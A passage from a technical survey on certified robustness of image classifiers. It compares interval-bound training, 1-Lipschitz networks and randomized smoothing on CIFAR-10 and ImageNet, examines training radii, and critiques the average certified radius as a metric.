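At 16/255 the two methods have nearly the same accuracy under attack. At 24/255 IBP is 1.6 points more accurate under attack, but its clean accuracy is 16.5 points lower, and the network mislabels three quarters of unaltered images. On CIFAR-100, IBP is worse on every measure available for both networks.

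Certification's share of the loss also falls as the radius grows. Measured against Mao and colleagues' standard CNN7, certification accounts for about 73 per cent of IBP's loss at 8/255, 45 per cent at 16/255 and 24 per cent at 24/255. The adversarially trained network loses so much accuracy at the largest radius that the certified one can't fall much further behind it. So the gap that De Bartolomeis and colleagues found doesn't keep widening indefinitely.

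### Two decompositions at 8/255

Matched tests use small networks because researchers can certify few larger ones under the ℓ∞ norm. Another approach is to compare the most accurate model of each kind, whatever its size and training data.

*VanillaBench* (2026) compares published robust models with standard ones. On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, the robust models have clean accuracies between 82 and 94 per cent, and the standard reference reaches 99.44 per cent. The certified network with the highest clean accuracy in the ℓ∞ table above is the ℓ∞-distance network trained with generated images, at 62.02 per cent. With the most accurate robust model as the intermediate step,

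robustness cost = 99.4 − 94 = 5.4 points

certification cost = 94 − 62.0 = 32 points

With Mao and colleagues' small networks, the same calculation gives

robustness cost = 91.3 − 78.7 = 12.6 points

certification cost = 78.7 − 54.3 = 24.4 points

The total loss is about 37 points in both comparisons, but certification accounts for 85 per cent of it with the best available models and 66 per cent with the matched ones.

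The choice of intermediate network can change the share just as much. A robust model at the bottom of the range in *VanillaBench*, with 82 per cent clean accuracy, would reduce certification's share from 85 to 53 per cent. Among small networks, using the lower of the two accuracy figures for Melis and colleagues' teacher, 17.7 points of the loss come from robustness and 19.9 from certification, so certification's share is again 53 per cent. That teacher was about as robust as EDAC, with 41.99 per cent accuracy under attack, but its clean accuracy was over 5 points lower. Some of the loss attributed to robustness therefore comes from a poor choice of adversarial training.

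Certification accounts for a larger share of the loss in larger models because size helps standard and adversarially trained networks more than networks trained with interval bounds. De Palma and colleagues could not apply pure IBP to PreActResNet18, a deeper network common in work on adversarial training, in the network's usual training setup. Before training, the network's IBP loss at a radius of 24/255 was about 2 × 10¹⁶, compared with about 900,000 for CNN7. At that radius, a method that combines attacks with IBP was most robust on a network with only five layers.

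Training on more data reduces the accuracy lost to robustness, as Raghunathan and colleagues found with unlabelled images. But extra data can also make some certified networks more accurate, so its effect on the share of the loss due to certification depends on the method. Some of the loss from robustness may remain with any amount of data. According to *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (2025), accuracy under attack on CIFAR-10 plateaus near 90 per cent partly because some of the altered images fool people too.

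### Verifying an adversarially trained network afterwards

A researcher can also train a network adversarially and try to prove its robustness afterward. The proof step doesn't reduce clean accuracy, because the verifier doesn't change the network. This approach shows how much robust accuracy is lost by requiring a proof when the network wasn't trained to make one easier.

The cost appears in certified accuracy instead. Mao and colleagues' verifier certified none of the ten images it tried at each radius, even on MNIST at 0.1, where the network withstood attacks on 99 per cent of images. Even if the verifier could certify a quarter of all images, a sample of ten would include none of them about 6 per cent of the time. De Palma's check on CIFAR-10 at 2/255, which certified 1.2 per cent of 500 images, is better evidence that the true share is tiny.

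More computing time may not help verifiers much. When Kaulen and colleagues cut the limit for certified CIFAR-10 networks from 1,000 to 100 seconds per image, they found the same Pareto fronts, so the extra time settled few additional images. Adversarially trained networks have more unstable neurons and should be even harder to verify. Very small networks, such as those that Tjeng and colleagues verified on MNIST, are an exception.

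An undecided image may be robust without a practical proof, or it may have an adversarial example that the attacks missed. At 8/255, the MTL-IBP network's robust accuracy lies between 35.4 and 36.0 per cent, while EDAC's could be anywhere from close to zero to 42.5 per cent. If EDAC's were far below 35 per cent, the MTL-IBP network would be more robust, and part of its 24-point loss would come from robustness rather than certification. Tjeng and colleagues' exact results on MNIST suggest that good attacks miss few adversarial examples, but nobody can yet check this for CNN7 on CIFAR-10.

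Unless attacks miss many adversarial examples, the loss of clean accuracy comes from training networks so that current verifiers can finish a proof in a reasonable time, rather than from requiring a proof at all. A mild version of this training has little effect on accuracy. At 8/255, De Palma and colleagues trained a network with a very small weight on the IBP loss, and it kept 76.3 per cent clean accuracy and 38.4 per cent under attack, close to the results of their ten-step adversarial training. But IBP couldn't certify the network on any image. Baader and colleagues' theorem shows that networks with accurate interval bounds exist for any continuous classifier, so accuracy and certifiability don't have to conflict, but no training method has found such networks for CIFAR-10 at this radius.

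The loss from certification also depends on how the network obtains its bounds. The largest LipNeXt model, which gets its ℓ2 bounds from 1-Lipschitz layers, reached 92.7 per cent clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 when certified at 36/255. *VanillaBench* lists an uncertified robust network that reaches 95.51 per cent at a radius of 0.5. The 2.8-point difference understates the loss from certification, since 0.5 is more than three times LipNeXt's radius, but it is still far smaller than the 20 to 32 points at ℓ∞ 8/255.

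## Randomized smoothing compared with deterministic certificates

Deterministic certificates restrict which networks can be used. Interval bounds work best on small ReLU networks, and 1-Lipschitz certificates need constrained layers. Randomized smoothing has neither restriction, because it only requires counting a network's predictions on noisy copies of an image. If architecture and loose bounds cause most of the accuracy loss, a smoothed classifier should lose less accuracy than a deterministic one at the same radius and with the same training data.

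### How the certificate works

Smoothing can start from any classifier, known as the base classifier. The smoothed classifier adds normal noise with standard deviation σ to every colour value, on a scale from 0 to 1. It predicts the class that the base classifier would choose most often over all such noisy copies. Nobody can compute these vote shares exactly, so in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* Cohen and colleagues estimate them in two steps. The base classifier first labels 100 noisy copies, and the most common label becomes the candidate. It then labels 100,000 new copies, and the votes for the candidate give a lower bound p on its true share. This bound is too high with a probability of at most 0.1 per cent. If p is above one half, the certified ℓ2 radius is

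R = σ · Φ⁻¹(p)

Otherwise the procedure abstains. Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations of a normal distribution, so Φ⁻¹(0.99) is about 2.33. With p = 0.99, the radius is 0.58 at σ = 0.25 and 1.16 at σ = 0.5. More noise gives a larger radius only if the base classifier can still label the noisier copies reliably.

To prove the formula, Cohen and colleagues looked for the base classifier that loses votes fastest among all those with a vote share of p. It has a flat decision boundary at right angles to the perturbation, and a perturbation of length δ lowers its share to

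Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − δ/σ)

Suppose the noise has standard deviation σ = 0.5 and the base classifier assigns the top class to a share p = 0.99 of noisy copies of the input. For the worst-case base classifier, a perturbation of length 0.5 lowers that share to 91 per cent, and one of length 1.16 lowers it to 50 per cent. Every other base classifier with the same initial share keeps at least as many votes for the top class, so the certificate holds for any network.

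This is the largest radius that the vote share alone can justify, but a particular network may be more robust. Suppose σ is 1 and a base classifier on a line outputs "negative" between −0.61 and 0.61 and "positive" everywhere else. At zero, "positive" gets 54 per cent of the vote, which certifies a radius of only 0.1. Yet moving the input in either direction increases the "positive" share, so no perturbation changes the smoothed prediction.

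Smoothed classifiers, like 1-Lipschitz networks, also have a score with a bounded Lipschitz constant. For any base classifier, the Lipschitz constant of Φ⁻¹(true vote share) is at most 1/σ. This bound comes from the noise, so it doesn't require constraints on the layers.

The number of copies also limits the radius. Even if all 100,000 copies get the same label, the lower bound is 0.001^(1/100,000), or about 0.99993, which gives a radius of about 3.8σ. With 10,000 copies, the limit is 3.2σ. At σ = 0.25, 100,000 unanimous votes certify a radius of only 0.95, so a radius of 1 needs more noise.

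### Three sources of accuracy loss

Smoothed classifiers lose accuracy mainly because they have to classify noisy images. At σ = 0.25, the noise on a CIFAR-10 image typically has an ℓ2 length of about 14, which is 24 times the radius of 0.58 in the example above. The table gives clean accuracy for two kinds of smoothed classifier. Cohen and colleagues trained the 2019 networks on noisy images, using a ResNet-110 for CIFAR-10 and a ResNet-50 for ImageNet. The 2022 classifiers remove the noise before classifying the image.

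| Data | σ | Trained on noise, 2019 | Diffusion denoising, 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0.12 | 83 | – |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.25 | 77 | 88.1 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.5 | 66 | 77.0 |
| CIFAR-10 | 1.0 | 47 | 49.5 |
| ImageNet | 0.25 | 67 | 82.8 |
| ImageNet | 0.5 | 57 | 77.1 |
| ImageNet | 1.0 | 44 | 60.0 |

A standard ResNet-50 reaches about 76 per cent on ImageNet, so the 2019 networks lost about 9, 19 and 32 points at the three noise levels.

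Abstentions also reduce accuracy, but by less. When Cohen and colleagues used their ImageNet classifier with σ = 0.25 to predict labels without certifying them, it abstained on 12 per cent of images using 100 noisy copies of each image and on 1 per cent using 10,000. Accuracy rose from 65 to 69 per cent with the larger number of copies. Most of the abstentions with 100 copies were on images that the classifier would have mislabelled anyway.

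The clean accuracy of 67 per cent in the table is slightly lower than 69, probably because the certification procedure counts an image only if the correct class gets more than half of the votes. With 1,000 classes, a class can win with less than half. The two measures can move in opposite directions. In *Adaptive Diffusion Denoised Smoothing* (2025), taking five votes instead of one for each draw of noise raised certified accuracy at radius zero but lowered clean accuracy.

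The last source of loss is using one noise level for every image. On ImageNet, a classifier with σ = 0.25 can't certify a radius of 1. One with σ = 1 can certify a radius of 3 for some images, but it mislabels more than half of unaltered images.

### Removing the noise first

Ordinary classifiers do badly under this much noise because they weren't trained on it. *Denoised Smoothing* (2020) introduced a way to use them without retraining, by putting a custom-trained denoiser in front. The denoiser and classifier together act as the base classifier, so the certificate doesn't change. But the denoisers were weak, and certified accuracy on ImageNet at a radius of 0.5 was only 33 per cent.

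Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues (2022), in *(Certified!!) Adversarial Robustness for Free!*, replaced the custom denoiser with an existing diffusion model and raised that figure to 71.1 per cent. A diffusion model learns to clean images of the form

√α · image + √(1 − α) · noise

where α falls as the noise level rises. To use it for smoothing, they choose the level at which (1 − α)/α equals σ², multiply the noisy image by √α, and run the denoiser once. A standard classifier then labels the result. Running the usual many-step process gives sharper pictures, but it often invents details that belong to another class.

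Better denoising can recover a lot of accuracy at the same noise level. Carlini and colleagues trained several diffusion models on CIFAR-10 and tested each with the same classifier. At σ = 0.5, accuracy was 60.1 per cent with a denoiser trained only for that level and 72.3 per cent with one trained on the full range of levels. Some of the accuracy lost with the single-level denoiser was therefore due to poor denoising, not to information destroyed by the noise.

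Carlini and colleagues use a large ImageNet classifier called BEiT, which reaches 88.6 per cent accuracy without smoothing. Smoothing at σ = 0.5 lowers its accuracy by 11.5 points, compared with 19 for the ResNet-50. At σ = 1 the losses are similar, at about 29 points for BEiT and 32 for the ResNet-50. Carlini and colleagues suggest that diffusion models add content that was not in the original image when the noise is extreme.

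Later work adapts the classifier to the denoiser's mistakes. *Confidence-aware Denoised Fine-tuning of Off-the-shelf Models for Certified Robustness* (2024) trains differently on denoised images that the classifier still recognizes and those it doesn't. By contrast, Hedayatnia, Tavassolipour and colleagues (2025), in *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift*, look for hard cases to train on by adjusting the noise in the direction that raises the classifier's loss after denoising.

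On CIFAR-10 at a radius of 1, Hedayatnia and colleagues' method certified 46.6 per cent of images and had 75.2 per cent clean accuracy. Cohen and colleagues had certified 22 per cent with the same architecture, a ResNet-110. On ImageNet, the newer method reached 79 per cent clean accuracy and 64 per cent certified accuracy at a radius of 1, compared with 76 and 59 per cent for ordinary fine-tuning on denoised images. This improvement is plausible, but its size is uncertain because Hedayatnia and colleagues tested certification on only 100 ImageNet images, which gives a standard error of almost 5 points.

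### Choosing the noise for each image

The noise level σ that gives the largest certified radius differs widely between images. A classifier can't simply calculate σ from its input, because the certificate requires the same noise distribution at the original and the perturbed image, and an attacker who changes the input could also change σ. *Towards Strong Certified Defense with Universal Asymmetric Randomization* (2025) raises this objection to earlier adaptive methods. Some of those methods store a region with its own noise level around each test image, which makes predictions depend on the images classified earlier.

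Sun, Mao and Vechev (2025), in *Dual Randomized Smoothing*, proved that the noise level σ may vary between images if it stays constant throughout each certified ball. They use a second smoothed classifier to choose σ and certify that choice. The final radius is the smaller of the two certified radii, and the two error probabilities are added. The table gives their ImageNet results, in which only the adaptive version has a fine-tuned classifier.

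| Noise level | Clean | Certified, 0.5 | Certified, 1.0 | Certified, 1.5 | Certified, 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed at 0.5 | 74.4 | 64.4 | 52.4 | 34.8 | 0.0 |
| Fixed at 1.0 | 56.0 | 47.8 | 37.4 | 29.4 | 24.0 |
| Adaptive | 74.0 | 60.6 | 48.0 | 33.6 | 17.0 |

The adaptive classifier has high clean accuracy and provides some certificates at a radius of 2. Neither fixed noise level achieves both, but at any single radius, one of them does better than the adaptive classifier. Adaptive noise is therefore useful when one classifier must handle several radii, but these results don't show that a shared noise level causes much of the accuracy loss at a radius chosen in advance. The adaptive method took 22.6 seconds to certify a CIFAR-10 image, compared with 14.1 seconds for ordinary smoothing.

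### Smoothing and LipNeXt on ImageNet

At an ℓ2 radius of 1, smoothed classifiers have much higher certified accuracy than LipNeXt, the best 1-Lipschitz network on ImageNet in the results above. The ensemble has the best earlier result without extra data in Carlini and colleagues' comparison.

| Classifier | Year | Pretrained classifier | Clean | Certified, 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LipNeXt, two billion parameters | 2026 | no | 41.0 | 22.4 |
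| Smoothed ResNet-50 | 2019 | no | 57 | 37 |
| Smoothed ensemble | 2022 | no | 57.0 | 44.6 |
| Diffusion denoising | 2022 | yes | 77.1 | 54.3 |
| Adaptive noise | 2025 | yes | 74.0 | 48.0 |
| Diffusion denoising, trained on hard noise | 2025 | yes | 79 | 64 |

Randomized smoothing requires much more computation than deterministic certification. LipNeXt certifies an image with a single run of the network, while smoothing usually takes 10,000 to 100,000 runs. Certifying one ImageNet image took Cohen and colleagues 110 seconds, and *RRISE* (2026) puts the time for all 50,000 test images at over 1,500 GPU-hours. Most researchers therefore test on 1,000 images or fewer. Prediction without a certificate is much faster, taking 0.15 seconds with 100 noisy copies of the image.

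The recent papers *RRISE* and *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (2026) aim to make certification faster. *RRISE* tries to predict the radius of a new image with fewer runs of the network.

Smoothing also gives a weaker guarantee, because at the usual error rate up to one certificate attempt in 1,000 can produce a radius that is too large. Hu, Hu and Fredrikson argue that this rules out smoothing where security is critical, and that lowering the error rate would take many more noisy copies. The claim about copies seems overstated, since with the same 100,000 copies, an error rate of one in a million lowers the largest possible radius only from 3.81σ to 3.64σ. Cohen and colleagues also found that certified accuracy hardly depended on the error rate.

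A randomized smoothing certificate covers the ideal vote over all possible noise, but a deployed classifier estimates that vote from a limited sample. An attacker may be able to push the vote close to a tie within the certified radius and make the classifier abstain. The attacker can't easily force a wrong answer, but a system that needs an answer every time could still fail.

### ℓ∞ perturbations in high dimension

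Smoothing is much less suited to the ℓ∞ norm, because covering an ℓ∞ ball of radius ε takes an ℓ2 radius of ε√d for an image with d colour values. At ε = 8/255, this radius is 1.74 on CIFAR-10 and 12.2 on ImageNet. Since a certificate based on 100,000 noisy copies has a radius of at most 3.8σ, σ must be at least 0.46 on CIFAR-10 and 3.2 on ImageNet, where it is more than three times the range from black to white.

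On CIFAR-10, certifying an ℓ∞ radius of 2/255 through smoothing requires an ℓ2 radius of only 0.43, and smoothing can beat the interval-based methods, as Chen and colleagues' diffusion classifier did. At 8/255, smoothing does much worse. Sun and colleagues' adaptive classifier certified 8.8 per cent of images at an ℓ2 radius of 1.75, while AD-CERT certifies 35.84 per cent at the corresponding ℓ∞ radius. Smoothed classifiers designed for large radii would probably narrow this gap.

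With Gaussian noise, a better proof can't certify a larger radius from the same vote shares. Cohen and colleagues showed that for every perturbation longer than the certified radius R, some base classifier with those vote shares produces a smoothed classifier whose prediction changes. The set of perturbations that vote shares can certify is therefore exactly an ℓ2 ball of radius R.

Changing the shape of the noise doesn't help much either, as long as it is independent for each colour value. Suppose the noise has standard deviation σ and the base classifier looks only at the average colour value. Averaging shrinks the noise to σ/√d, but an attacker who raises every value by ε raises the average by the full ε. For large d, the vote is lost once ε exceeds about

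σ · Φ⁻¹(p) / √d

which is the same limit as for normal noise. Real classifiers don't work this way, but a certificate that knows only the vote share has to allow for one that does.

High resolution by itself doesn't make the limit worse. If a classifier first averages each two-by-two block of pixels, it can tolerate twice as much noise with the same accuracy, so its certified ℓ2 radius doubles. The factor √d also doubles, so the ℓ∞ radius stays the same. Averaging a 224-by-224 ImageNet picture in seven-by-seven blocks would produce a 32-by-32 picture and reduce noise of 3.2 to 0.46. The noise would then be the same as on CIFAR-10, but the classifier would have to distinguish 1,000 classes.

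### How much the lead depends on extra data

Carlini and colleagues' classifier was trained on more images than ImageNet contains, so its lead over LipNeXt doesn't compare the certificates fairly. The smoothed ResNet-50 is a fairer comparison because it was trained only on ImageNet and has far fewer parameters than LipNeXt. Its clean accuracy is still 16 points higher than LipNeXt's, and its certified accuracy is about 15 points higher. LipNeXt's clean accuracy is 35 points below a standard ResNet-50's, while the smoothed model's is 19 points below. Neither the data nor a shortage of training images makes the extra 16-point loss unavoidable, so almost half of LipNeXt's loss at this radius must come from its architecture, bounds or training.

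In an older comparison, Cohen and colleagues smoothed a network with the same small residual architecture that Wong and colleagues had trained with convex relaxations in 2018, and certified more images at all but the smallest radii. They attributed the difference to over-regularization, which had driven many of the relaxation-trained network's weights to zero. Training on noise avoids this problem because it doesn't use bounds.

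On CIFAR-10, Carlini and colleagues measured the effect of pretraining by fine-tuning two classifiers on denoised images. One was a Wide-ResNet trained only on CIFAR-10, as the diffusion model was, and the other was a transformer pretrained on a much larger set of photographs.

| Classifier | Standard, clean | Smoothed, clean | Certified, 0.25 | Certified, 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wide-ResNet, CIFAR-10 only | 95.2 | 85.9 | 76.7 | 63.8 |
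| Transformer, pretrained | 97.9 | 91.2 | 79.3 | 65.5 |

Pretraining added 5.3 points of clean accuracy but only 1.7 to 2.6 points of certified accuracy. At a radius of 1, where both models need more noise, the Wide-ResNet had slightly higher certified accuracy (36.4 per cent compared with 35.5).

The larger LipNeXt model trained with generated images reaches 92.7 per cent clean accuracy on CIFAR-10, higher than either smoothed classifier. But it certifies only 55.8 per cent of images at a radius of 0.42, fewer than either smoothed classifier certifies at 0.5. Smoothing therefore doesn't always give higher clean accuracy, but its certified accuracy falls less as the radius grows.

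Extra data matters more on ImageNet. Clean accuracy rose by 20 points and certified accuracy by about 10 from the ensemble to diffusion denoising. Pretraining, model size and the denoiser changed together, so it is unclear how much each contributed. The standard classifier also improved, so the 11.5-point loss in clean accuracy should be measured from its accuracy of 88.6 per cent.

The 11.5-point drop in accuracy is not a lower limit for robust classifiers in general. Smoothing adds noise whose norm is hundreds of times larger than that of the perturbations it protects against, which destroys some of the information in the image before classification. A classifier that works on the unaltered image avoids this loss, but none with a deterministic certificate has yet matched smoothing on ImageNet at this radius.

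## The training radius and the shape of accuracy-radius curves

The largest LipNeXt had 57.0 per cent clean accuracy on ImageNet when Hu, Hu and Fredrikson trained it for an ℓ2 radius of 36/255, but 41.0 per cent when they trained it for a radius of 1. The architecture, images and type of certificate were the same, so the 16-point difference comes from the training radius. A figure for the accuracy cost is therefore hard to interpret without the training radius.

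### Two curves that cross

An accuracy-radius curve plots certified accuracy against the evaluation radius. It equals clean accuracy at radius zero and never rises as the radius grows, because a proof for one ball also covers every smaller ball around the same image. The curves of two networks can cross, as in this example from CIFAR-10 under the ℓ2 norm.

| Network | Parameters | Clean | Certified, 36/255 | Certified, 72/255 | Certified, 108/255 |
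|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AOL Large | 136 million | 71.6 | 64.0 | 56.4 | 49.0 |
| LipNeXt | 256 million | 85.0 | 73.2 | 58.8 | 43.3 |

AOL, a 1-Lipschitz network from Prach and Lampert's *Almost-Orthogonal Layers for Efficient General-Purpose Lipschitz Networks* (2022), rescales the columns of each weight matrix so that no layer can increase the distance between two inputs. LipNeXt's accuracy is 13.4 points higher than AOL's at the smallest measured radius and 5.7 points lower at the largest. The two curves cross at a radius of about 83/255, estimated by linear interpolation between the measured points.

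Against the 94 per cent baseline used earlier for CIFAR-10, AOL loses 22 points of clean accuracy and LipNeXt loses 9, but AOL certifies more images at a radius of 108/255. On CIFAR-100, LipNeXt stays ahead up to that radius, though its lead shrinks from 13.7 points of clean accuracy to 1.5 points of certified accuracy.

### Too small and too large a training radius

AOL's flat curve comes mostly from its training target. Like Chiron and colleagues, Prach and Lampert subtracted an offset u from the correct class's score during training to force a lead of about u. Certifying a radius r requires a lead of √2·r, so the training radius is u/√2. AOL Large used u = √2, which gives a training radius of 1.

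Prach and Lampert also trained the smallest AOL network with five different offsets and changed the loss temperature in proportion. The table gives the offsets as training radii.

| Training radius | Clean | Certified, 36/255 | Certified, 72/255 | Certified, 108/255 | Certified, 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/16 | 79.8 | 45.3 | 16.7 | 3.3 | 0.0 |
| 1/4 | 77.4 | 63.0 | 47.6 | 33.0 | 2.5 |
| 1 | 70.4 | 62.6 | 55.0 | 47.9 | 22.2 |
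| 4 | 59.8 | 55.5 | 50.9 | 46.5 | 30.8 |
| 16 | 48.2 | 45.2 | 42.2 | 39.4 | 28.6 |

The network trained at a radius of 1/16, less than half of 36/255, keeps high clean accuracy but certifies little. Increasing the training radius to 1/4 lowers clean accuracy by 2.4 points and raises certified accuracy at 36/255 by 17.7 points. Increasing it again to 1 lowers clean accuracy by another 7 points. Certified accuracy barely changes at 36/255 but rises by almost 15 points at 108/255. A training radius of 16 is too large, because the network does worse than the one trained at 4 in every column of the table.

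In each certified column, the best network had a training radius between about 1.8 and 4 times the evaluation radius. The five training radii are spaced a factor of four apart, so the best multiple could be well above or below these values.

### Why designers train beyond the evaluation radius

In 2018, Gowal and colleagues were already training with a radius larger than the evaluation radius, and they found that this made robustness generalize better. This is probably because certified radii are slightly smaller for new images than for training images. If the training radius equals the evaluation radius, many test images fall just short of it.

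Gowal et al. (2018) trained MNIST networks with interval bound propagation (IBP) at ℓ∞ radii of 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4 and tested each one over a range of radii. The network trained at 0.2 certified the most images at an evaluation radius of 0.1, and the network trained at 0.4 certified the most at 0.2 and 0.3. The network trained at 0.4 certified 95.52 per cent of images at 0.2, 91.95 per cent at 0.3 and 85.12 per cent at 0.4. Its clean accuracy was 98.34 per cent, only 0.6 percentage points below the 98.94 per cent of the network trained at 0.2. On CIFAR-10 and SVHN, they used a training radius only 10 per cent above the evaluation radius, such as 8.8/255 for 8/255.

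In the same MNIST comparison, however, the best training radius for the convex-relaxation method of Wong and colleagues always equalled the evaluation radius. The method's clean accuracy had already fallen to 86.48 per cent at a radius of 0.3, so training at a larger radius probably lowered accuracy too much to help.

Kaulen and colleagues found in their search that raising the ratio of training radius to evaluation radius increased plain IBP's certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 8/255 and on TinyImageNet. MTL-IBP improved most on TinyImageNet, where its settings differed from earlier ones mainly in a rescaled training radius and a smaller weight on the IBP loss.

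Hu, Hu and Fredrikson set LipNeXt's maximum training radius on ImageNet to 1.5 times the evaluation radius. They trained one network with a maximum of 54/255 for evaluation at 36/255, and another with a maximum of 1.5 for evaluation at 1. Their ablations vary the architecture and the optimizer but not this factor, so its separate effect is unknown.

### Raising the radius gradually

Training with interval bounds rarely works if it starts at the full radius, because an untrained network's bounds are so loose that training shrinks the weights until the output hardly depends on the image.

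Gowal and colleagues therefore began with ordinary training, then raised the radius linearly from zero to its final value. On CIFAR-10, the ordinary phase took 5,000 of 100,000 training steps and the increase took another 50,000. On MNIST, the two phases took 2,000 and 10,000 of 60,000 steps. Without the gradual increase, no MNIST network trained for a radius of 0.4 got above 11.35 per cent accuracy, which is the share of ones in the MNIST test set. The best of these networks therefore presumably labelled every digit a one.

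Later methods start from better initial weights and no longer fail completely, but they still need the schedule. When Nurlanov, Schmidt and Bernard (2023) removed it from Fast-IBP on CIFAR-10 in *Adaptive Certified Training*, clean accuracy fell from 48.94 to 33.44 per cent. With a weight of 0.8 on the ordinary loss, it fell less, from 62.84 to 52.10 per cent. A badly chosen schedule can thus reduce clean accuracy as much as a badly chosen radius. Kaulen and colleagues traced some of MTL-IBP's improvement at 2/255 to a longer phase of ordinary training before the radius starts to rise. They allowed up to five passes through the data, while earlier work used at most one.

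### A separate radius for each image

A shared training radius asks the same of every image. For one that lies close to another class, the full radius may be out of reach, and the loss then keeps pushing the network towards a target it can't meet. Nurlanov and colleagues' method, ACERT, gives each image its own radius and recalculates it at every training step:

1. Compute IBP's bounds for the image. Let R(ε) be the highest upper limit among the wrong classes minus the lower limit of the correct class. If R(ε) is negative, the image is certified at radius ε.
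2. If the network misclassifies the unaltered image, set the image's radius to zero. If R is still negative at a chosen maximum radius, use that maximum. Otherwise find the radius at which R is zero. R never falls as ε grows, so a standard root-finding routine usually needs only two to four rounds.
3. Compute the training loss from IBP's bounds at this radius.
4. Add the ordinary loss with a weight κ, as in IBP training, and update the network.

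Suppose R is −3 for an unaltered image and rises by 1 for each 1/255 of radius. IBP can certify this image up to 3/255. Fast-IBP would train on it at 8.8/255, where R is 5.8 and the loss is large. ACERT trains at 3/255, where R is zero. If w is one of the network's weights, the certified radius changes with w at the rate

−(rate at which R changes with w) / (rate at which R changes with ε)

The denominator is positive, so any update that lowers R at this point also enlarges the certified radius. The image's target moves outwards as the network improves. ACERT still raises the maximum gradually early in training, because without that cap its clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell by almost 10 points.

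Nurlanov and colleagues tested ACERT with CNN7 networks on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and TinyImageNet, using maximum ℓ∞ radii of 0.4, 8.8/255 and 1/255 respectively. Their main measure was the average certified radius, expressed as a percentage of the maximum radius. They averaged the largest certified radius for each test image, counting misclassified images as zero. They computed all certificates with IBP.

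They varied κ to trace how this average changed with clean accuracy. At 75 per cent clean accuracy on CIFAR-10, ACERT's average was 18 per cent of the maximum and Fast-IBP's was 9 per cent. At 38 per cent clean accuracy on TinyImageNet, the averages were 14 and 7 per cent of the maximum. The next table shows other points on these curves, with certified accuracy at 8/255 for CIFAR-10 and 1/255 for TinyImageNet.

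| Data | Method | κ | Clean | Average certified radius, % of maximum | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Fast-IBP | 0 | 48.94 | 41.23 | 34.97 |
| CIFAR-10 | Fast-IBP | 0.8 | 62.84 | 40.70 | 23.71 |
| CIFAR-10 | ACERT | 0 | 62.21 | 41.80 | 26.61 |
| CIFAR-10 | ACERT | 0.25 | 64.63 | 41.20 | 24.41 |
| TinyImageNet | Fast-IBP | 0 | 25.08 | 21.06 | 17.29 |
| TinyImageNet | Fast-IBP | 0.85 | 30.67 | 19.90 | 11.51 |
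| TinyImageNet | ACERT | 0 | 32.66 | 21.38 | 12.42 |

With κ at zero, ACERT has 13 points more clean accuracy than Fast-IBP on CIFAR-10 and about the same average radius, but its certified accuracy at 8/255 is 8 points lower. Fast-IBP can make most of the same trade with a higher κ. At about 62 per cent clean accuracy, ACERT leads by 1.1 points of average radius and 2.9 points of certified accuracy. Its average radius is double that of Fast-IBP only at higher clean accuracy, where both averages are small. On MNIST, ACERT gained 0.8 points of clean accuracy and 0.3 points of average radius.

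A simplified version gets much of the benefit without root-finding by using a radius of zero for misclassified images and the current maximum for all others. It reached 54.35 per cent clean accuracy and an average radius of 42.37 per cent in the same training time as Fast-IBP. Leaving misclassified images out of the robustness target thus recovered 5.4 of the 13 points. With two rounds of root-finding, each training step took about 3.3 times as long as with Fast-IBP.

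### One number for the whole curve

The average certified radius equals the area under the accuracy-radius curve, because each of the N images adds a strip of height 1/N that runs from zero to its certified radius. It is a convenient summary and became a standard measure for smoothed classifiers. But two curves that cross can have the same area, and the area can grow while accuracy falls.

Suppose two smoothed classifiers use noise with σ = 0.5 on 100 test images. The first classifies 70 correctly. Its vote share is 0.99 on 50 easy images, for a radius of 1.16, and 0.60 on 20 hard images, for a radius of 0.13. The second raises the share on the easy images to 0.999, for a radius of 1.55, but gets all the hard ones wrong.

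average radius, first = 0.5 · 1.16 + 0.2 · 0.13 ≈ 0.61

average radius, second = 0.5 · 1.55 ≈ 0.77

The second model scores 27 per cent higher, although its clean accuracy is 20 points lower. Getting the hard images wrong barely lowered the average because they had contributed so little to it.

Sun, Mao and colleagues (2024) argue in *Average Certified Radius is a Poor Metric for Randomized Smoothing* that researchers should abandon the measure. They prove that a classifier that gives every input the same label can reach any average radius if the certification uses enough noisy copies of each input. Their example, with two equally common classes and σ = 1, compares such a constant classifier with one that labels 90 per cent of the noisy copies of every image correctly. The constant classifier has a higher average radius with 50 copies per image (0.565 against 0.544), a lower one with 100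 (0.750 against 0.756) and a higher one again with 200 (0.913 against 0.909). With the usual 100,000 copies, it scores about 1.9 and the other classifier scores less than 1.3, although the other classifier's smoothed prediction is right on every image.

This bias arises because the certified radius rises very steeply as the vote nears unanimity. Raising a vote share from 0.99 to 0.999 adds as much radius as raising it from zero to 0.76. Sun and colleagues checked whether real training methods favour easy images by comparing how strongly easy and hard images influence the network's weights. Easy images had 0.45 times the influence of hard ones in plain training on noisy images, but 4.28 times in CAT-RS, the method from *Confidence-aware Training of Smoothed Classifiers for Certified Robustness*.

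They also built a method that openly exploits the bias. It discards hard images partway through training, samples images with large certified radii more often, and searches for noise that fools the classifier on easy images. The table gives CIFAR-10 results at σ = 0.5.

| Training | Average radius | Clean | Certified, 0.25 | Certified, 0.5 | Certified, 1.0 | Certified, 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
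| Noise only | 0.562 | 68.7 | 57.6 | 45.7 | 23.7 | 9.4 |
| CAT-RS | 0.757 | 62.3 | 56.8 | 50.5 | 38.5 | 27.1 |
| Focus on easy images | 0.760 | 59.3 | 54.8 | 49.6 | 38.9 | 29.0 |

The method with the highest average radius has the lowest clean accuracy, 9.4 points below plain noise training. It does improve certified accuracy at large radii, and Sun and colleagues acknowledge that the field has made progress there. They object that average radius does not show the loss at small radii. Of the 13 papers they reviewed from 2020 to 2024, seven claimed the best results based on average radius without improving certified accuracy at every radius.

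Noise level complicates comparisons further, since according to *Hidden Cost of Randomized Smoothing* (2020) the average radius first rises with σ and then falls.

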